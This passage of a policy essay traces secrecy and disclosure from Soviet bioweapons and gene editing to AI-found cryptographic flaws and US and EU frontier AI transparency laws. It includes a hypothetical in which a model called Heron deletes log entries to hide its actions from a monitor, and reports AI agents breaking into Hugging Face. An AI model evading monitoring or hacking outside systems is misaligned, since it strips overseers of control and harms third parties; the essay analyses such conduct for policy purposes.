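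The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. It forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, was already expanding its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in about 1974 that looked like a civilian drug company and did make some medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

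In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The US government suspected a weapons accident and asked for an explanation in 1980. But the meat story seemed plausible to some well-informed Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the United States to give up its own biological weapons. Soviet doctors were still presenting the story at American meetings in 1988.

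The cover-up failed because individuals exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the army laboratory.

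The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years before Russia admitted it. American suspicions did not end the programme, because the convention gave other countries no practical way to prove a violation. A company would struggle to hide a programme for that long, because it does not control the press, the hospitals or the borders.

### The dispute over publishing bird flu research

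In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The NIH had helped pay for both projects. They were not secret, but few people outside the field had heard of them until the papers were submitted to Science and Nature.

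In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and they later extended the pause to about a year.

Withholding the details proved impractical. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta, and copies of the papers were circulating. Nobody had a system for giving the details only to the health laboratories that needed them. In March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, the board supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science. He applied under protest and received it.

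The dispute led officials to review such work earlier. From 2012 US agencies screened proposals for dangerous experiments before paying for them, and from 2014 to 2017 the government withheld funding for some of them. Journal editors see the work only after it is done, as do regulators who check AI models only at release. Grant screening happens earlier, but it misses researchers who do not need government money.

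### He Jiankui's edited embryos

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, did not need approval from any such funder. He edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, but they carried no serious penalties. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed.

He Jiankui's staff, the parents and several American scientists knew about the project. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected in an email, but he remained an adviser to one of He's companies and did not alert the public. Scientists with such information had no obvious authority to report it to.

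The public found out that November, when the journalist Antonio Regalado discovered the trial in a Chinese medical registry. He Jiankui then released videos he had prepared for the announcement. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also found that the team had forged ethics documents. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

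The punishment may deter others, but it came too late to protect the three children. He had registered the trial and prepared publicity because he wanted credit for being first. Someone who wanted only the result could have kept the work secret for much longer.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires declarations and inspections, which the biological treaty does not. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and a plan for destroying both. It must also declare civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the destruction of weapons and visit a selection of the civilian plants. The treaty bars members from selling some of the listed chemicals to countries outside it, so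 the chemical industry has a commercial reason to want its government to join.

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. They destroyed all of it under inspection, although the United States did not finish until July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has verifiably eliminated so many weapons of mass destruction.

As in Iraq's nuclear programme, inspectors could check what a country declared more easily than find what it left out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack killed hundreds near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors then found traces of chemicals that did not match the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people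 in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved, while Assad had declared fewer than 30.

Inspection did not stop the Syrian attacks, but it did take most of the known stockpile out of a civil war.

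Russia is a more disputed case. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had never declared any Novichoks. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, and Russia prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets.

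The treaty lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever used this power. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish, and might have to show how it came by its suspicions.

### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Two people used to need a shared secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it.

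James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out the primes from the product is very hard. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method in 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but made little use of the idea and kept it secret.

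Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same idea in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ kept its role in inventing public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but outside researchers came up with the idea six years after GCHQ did, and with Cocks's method four years after he did. They had no stolen documents and needed very little equipment, so a secret of this kind lasts only until someone else works on the same problem.

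### The Clipper chip and export controls

Once strong encryption was public, the US government tried to control how people used it. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Buying the chip was voluntary, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in.

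The encryption method, Skipjack, was secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it, a small example of confidential oversight. In July 1993 the experts reported finding no significant weakness.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in another part of the design. Each message began with a 128-bit field that identified the sending chip to the police and contained the message's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip would decrypt a message only if this field passed a check. But the check used a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random field would pass one time in 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Blaze's test card could try one field every 38 milliseconds, so it would take about 42 minutes on average to find a false field that worked. A user could then use the NSA's encryption while leaving the police with a useless key.

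The five experts had reported on Skipjack itself, and the flaw was elsewhere, so they had not necessarily done a bad job. Blaze found it by experimenting on a device, without needing to know the secret method. Few people outside the government bought Clipper products, and officials soon dropped the plan. Public opposition would probably have ended it even without Blaze's discovery.

Export controls lasted longer. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies often sold foreigners software limited to 40-bit keys. In 1997, a student used a network of 250 computers to find the right key, out of about 1.1 trillion, in three and a half hours. Phil Zimmermann's strong encryption program, PGP, spread abroad after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed PGP's code as a book, which they could export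 legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. American companies had largely obeyed the controls, but this could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who could write their own. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export-grade encryption years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

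### The AI-found weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began finding weaknesses in cryptography themselves, and at first they published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, neither of which threatened a system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

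Anthropic was more careful that autumn with a larger set of results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards rely on lattice problems that are supposed to be too hard even for quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. On 16 November Anthropic gave its results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of outside cryptographers. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the papers and the panel published its review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

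The main result is a faster quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. If *n* measures the size of each structured part, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*. Leaving out some factors, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas growth like 2ⁿ would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Enlarging *n* therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But the US standards keep *n* at 256 and add more parts instead, and the omitted factors are enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. It expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the strongest versions they could. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how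 hard they had tried to break them.

Rumours of something more serious were already circulating. The security writer Bruce Schneier cautioned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a publishable result is very different from one that lets someone read real messages. Then, on 2 December, three US agencies announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not say which methods were affected.

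Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

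There is a reasonable case for treating the two sets of results differently. Publishing the lattice attack gave criminals nothing they could use, but publishing an attack on current encryption would help them until the weakness was removed. That may take years, because companies must replace the affected method in huge numbers of devices. In response to the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

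Withholding the details also causes problems. Outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, as they could with the lattice results. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian warned that frightened organisations might rush their upgrades and disable important systems. The secret is also leaking, because officials could not tell people what to replace without giving some idea of what was weak. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. According to Soghoian, the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda used the guidance to work out that the target might be a common type of elliptic-curve encryption, much as Flerov had drawn conclusions from missing physics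 papers in 1942.

The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could too, much as the Stanford and MIT researchers independently arrived at GCHQ's invention. Foreign developers could find weaknesses without seeing the American results if they had a good enough model and a reason to look.

The US government may now restrict the research as well as its publication. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for people doing such work and a right to see significant findings first. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research at the NSA's request. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports of such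 a request. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is right to make these decisions. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people trust encryption because experts have tried hard to break it, and that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of export controls supports her point about adversaries.

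### When rules changed what people did

| Case | What the rules restricted | Who could see the work | What stayed hidden | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Risky experiments | Scientists, funders and the press | One breach, for some months | Laboratories paused, then took graded precautions |
| Soviet biological weapons | All development and production | Soviet insiders | Most of the programme, for about 17 years | Work continued in secret |
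| Bird flu papers | Details of methods, briefly | Funders, reviewers and conference audiences | Very little | Full publication, then earlier screening |
| Edited embryos | Pregnancies with edited embryos | He's team and a few confidants | The pregnancies and births | Prison and a new criminal law |
| Chemical weapons | All weapons, plus some civilian chemicals | Inspectors, at declared sites | Part of Syria's programme | 72,304 tonnes destroyed, but Syrian attacks continued |
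| GCHQ's invention | All publication | GCHQ and the NSA | The invention, for 27 years | Outsiders reinvented it within six |
| Clipper chip | Nothing, since use was voluntary | Five reviewers, then testers such as Blaze | The encryption method, until 1998 | Few buyers |
| Encryption exports | Sales of strong products abroad | Everyone, since the methods were public | Very little | Foreign products, then relaxation |
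| Lattice results, 2026 | Publication, for two weeks | A review panel, then everyone | Which other attacks had failed | Advice to continue the upgrade |
| Other AI-found weaknesses, 2026 | Publication of methods and targets | Two companies, governments and some briefed firms | Methods, targets and dates | Faster upgrades and possible limits on research |

Rules worked best on people who needed something from whoever enforced them. Biologists needed NIH grants, and chemical companies needed to trade. The Soviet army needed nothing from the other members of the biological weapons treaty. He Jiankui could pay for his experiment without a grant from a body that would have refused it. AI companies are more like the chemical industry, since they need chips, electricity, investors and customers. A government laboratory with its own chips would be closer to the Soviet case.

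American software companies obeyed the export rules on encryption, but the policy still failed because it depended on foreigners whom the rules did not bind. Restrictions on AI in one country would have the same weakness if developers elsewhere could build similar models.

### Secrets that nobody has exposed

People know about the concealment in these cases because it failed or because those responsible chose to reveal it. Pasechnik defected, Assad's government fell, Regalado searched a registry, and GCHQ opened its files. If GCHQ had kept them closed, historians would still believe that Diffie and Hellman were the first to think of public-key cryptography, and nobody would list GCHQ's work as a secret.

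A count of known cases makes concealment look less successful than it is, because it omits projects that are still secret. Suppose each secret project has a 5% chance of exposure every year. The public would know about roughly 64% of them after 20 years, but only about 10% after two. Frontier AI is a young industry, so the number of secret projects exposed so far is a particularly poor guide to how many there are.

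Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had already found the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026 and kept them for its own use. Only people with access to classified information know whether it did. GCHQ's record shows that an agency can keep a mathematical discovery secret for decades, but it is not evidence that the NSA did so here.

Suspicion can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, convinced that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Their inspectors later searched the country for more than a year and found only old munitions.

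## What do transparency laws reveal about AI developers?

Without reliable reports, outsiders can overlook a dangerous project or suspect one that does not exist. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to publish some information about their models and to report some incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has broader rules.

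### The idea of "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. According to Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, Newsom shared the bill's aim but thought it was too sweeping and did not suit the pace of technological change. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. In their 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify".

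Companies know more about their models than officials do, and AI changes quickly. A government may choose the wrong safety rules if it writes detailed ones early, or act too late if it waits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, call this an "evidence dilemma". The proposed answer is to let companies choose their own safety practices but make them disclose those practices and the evidence behind them. Officials can then check the companies' claims with help from outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports, and use what they learn to write better rules.

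California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A large developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could truthfully report that none did. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

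### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run the finished model. Heron, at 10²⁷ operations, is at ten times the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

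A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

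The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risks of internal use. The company sets the thresholds itself, and no authority has to approve them. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The duty begins when outsiders can use the model, so Heron's developer could use the model internally for a year without publishing a report.

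Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
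- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

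These definitions leave out a great deal. If a thief copied Heron's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading unless somebody got hurt. The law also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. The fourth heading comes closest to covering the attack, because the agents got around restrictions. But getting around a restriction is not always deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has risen.

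### Protection for employees, and penalties

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, this protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to newspapers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give its users monthly updates.

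If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents can rely on this high standard. An engineer who maintains Heron's servers and notices a problem would probably have to use California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees covered.

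Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident, misleads people about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For any company big enough to owe the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

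### One incident from discovery to publication

Suppose that on the morning of 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that Heron, while doing the company's own coding work, has been deleting log entries, which hid its actions from a monitoring program. Nobody has been hurt. The safety team decides the same morning that this deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's and Illinois's laws will also be in force by then, and Heron runs partly in New York.

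| Date | What the company or state must do | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company identifies a reportable incident | The staff involved |
| 4 March | Report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours | A New York AI office, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| 16 March | Report to California within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
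| Within about three months | Send summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | The same state bodies |
| 1 January 2028 | California and New York complete their annual reports | Governors and legislators, without the company's name |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois completes its first annual report | The governor and legislators, without the company's name |

The reports to California can be brief. They give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Heron's customers might never hear about the deleted log entries unless the company told them or someone leaked the story.

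If the safety team had concluded on the first morning that the deception did not materially raise catastrophic risk, the company would not have had to file an incident report. It also would not have had to file one if Heron had broken into another company's server without deceiving its own developer or causing a catastrophe. SB 53 gives the server's owner no right to be told about the break-in, although other laws might.

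### How New York, Illinois and Europe differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. She thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments she signed in March 2026 copy most of California's definitions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

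New York is stricter in other ways. Developers' frameworks there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while in California they need only describe how it "approaches" each one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write further rules. Large developers will pay for the office. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, these developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their main owners and contact people. This is closer to registering a company than to licensing a model, because the statement contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

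Illinois went further on verification. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require yearly independent audits (Dougherty, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, but the company may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

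The company chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company that set itself low standards could pass.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market must publish a summary of their training data, which none of the three state laws requires. They must also keep technical documents that the European Commission's AI Office can demand. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

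Companies can show that they meet these duties through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office sees much more than the public, because companies need to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act mainly concerns models on the market, so most of it may not apply to a model that a company only uses internally.

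| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed or used in the state | Models above 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
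| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| **What the public gets** | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks, release reports and redacted audits | Training-data summaries and some safety summaries |
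| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest European fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's penalty for one violation.

### What the public has learned so far

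Much of what SB 53 makes companies publish was already public. According to the law's preamble, the main developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. Under SB 53, breaking a framework can now lead to a penalty. Anthropic responded in December 2025 by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its older safety policy as a voluntary document. A company that does this can promise more in the voluntary document than the law requires it to deliver, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

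In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. The Midas Project could make its case because the framework was public, but if ambiguity is a good defence, companies have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

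There is little other evidence about enforcement. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws, which have not taken effect, and the EU has been able to impose fines for only four months. California's incident reports are confidential, so outsiders do not know how many the state has received or whether any were late. The first official summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

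The most revealing disclosures of 2026 were the companies' own accounts of break-ins by their agents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, though the law might have forced a company to disclose a worse incident. These disclosures suggest that embarrassment, pressure from victims and press coverage have so far produced more information than the incident rules.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Companies can submit the information, and the researchers collect it for those that don't. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35,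 while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall may have come from changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A high score shows only that a company has published information, and its model could still be unsafe. The 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are only a baseline for judging the law. Companies were most secretive about training data, compute, and how people use their models. SB 53 requires little or nothing on these subjects, so a company could comply fully and still score badly.

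### Gaps that remain

In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues judged SB 53 a critical first step but identified three weaknesses. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, the government needs enough information about serious incidents, and the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It must also decide how much detail to expect in frameworks and how to separate urgent incident reports from minor ones.

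The Carnegie report comes from people who know the subject unusually well but are not detached from it. Scott Singer, who led the work, was a lead writer of the 2025 report that inspired the law. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their criticisms deserve some extra weight because people who favour an approach have little motive to exaggerate its faults.

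Newsom had already begun to respond on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to expand incident reporting and make independent verification compulsory (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

The largest gap in what transparency laws reveal is probably AI research done by AI. Anthropic chose to publish its estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Another company could measure this differently or publish nothing. Under SB 53, a company's confidential summary of internal risks might mention the subject, but only if the company had assessed it as a possible cause of catastrophe.

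In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The aim is to give the federal government a closer view of this work, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a rule would be most useful if every company had to report the same measures. The number of experiments that AI plans and runs without a person's approval would be a better sign that people are losing track of the work than the share of code AI writes. Rivals could also learn from these figures, which is a reasonable argument for giving officials the details and publishing only broad ranges.

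### Objections to transparency laws

Many critics regard these laws as paperwork. Moses points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both can be right, since publishing a promise makes it easier to enforce but doesn't ensure that it is kept or adequate. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies keep their promises, but nobody has a duty to check whether the promises are adequate.

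Developers worry about exposing trade secrets, and all three state laws let them redact documents to protect those secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a fair compromise if someone can compare the two versions. The auditor can do so in Illinois, but California's law gives no official a routine right to, which makes it hard to tell whether a redaction was necessary.

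Incident reports raise a different problem, because only officials can read them. They provide confidential oversight, even though the laws that require them have "transparency" in their names or headings. California's legislators justified the confidentiality by arguing that publication could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. That argument is strong while a vulnerability is still open, but much weaker a year after the company has fixed it. An annual report that gave only the number of incidents would not let outside researchers learn from any of them.

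Confidential reports could reach more governments if states shared them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would help states without their own AI laws, but it would not inform the public.

The federal government objects that companies should not have to follow a different law in each state. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

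The three states have tried to meet this objection by making their laws similar. Legislators estimate that these states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect created a national standard, since developers operate their frontier models in all three. Each state can accept reports that follow a federal rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as its own. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers must obey SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

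## Would licensing put AI development under public control?

Licensing would let officials refuse a developer permission to train or release a model. They lack that power under the state disclosure laws, though they can fine developers. Governments have licensed medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. Since June 2026, the US government has influenced when companies release frontier models and who gets them first, through a scheme it calls voluntary and refuses to publish.

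### How a licence works

A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In the United States, for example, a company with a new drug tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. The trials may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. If they go well, the company submits its data with an application to sell the drug, and the agency's scientists usually spend ten months to a year checking the data. The agency may also inspect the factory. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

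Regulators can be slow to withdraw approval. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft. It also licenses airlines and pilots. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve a nuclear plant before construction starts and check the finished plant before the operator loads fuel. After that, its inspectors work at the site full time.

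These agencies still depend on what companies tell them. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain how new flight-control software behaved. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Licensing did not prevent the crashes, but it gave regulators the power to ground every 737 MAX within days of the second one.

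### What would an AI licence cover?

An AI licence could apply at any of five points. For Heron, they would work like this:

| Licence for | What the authority could judge | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff and safety procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
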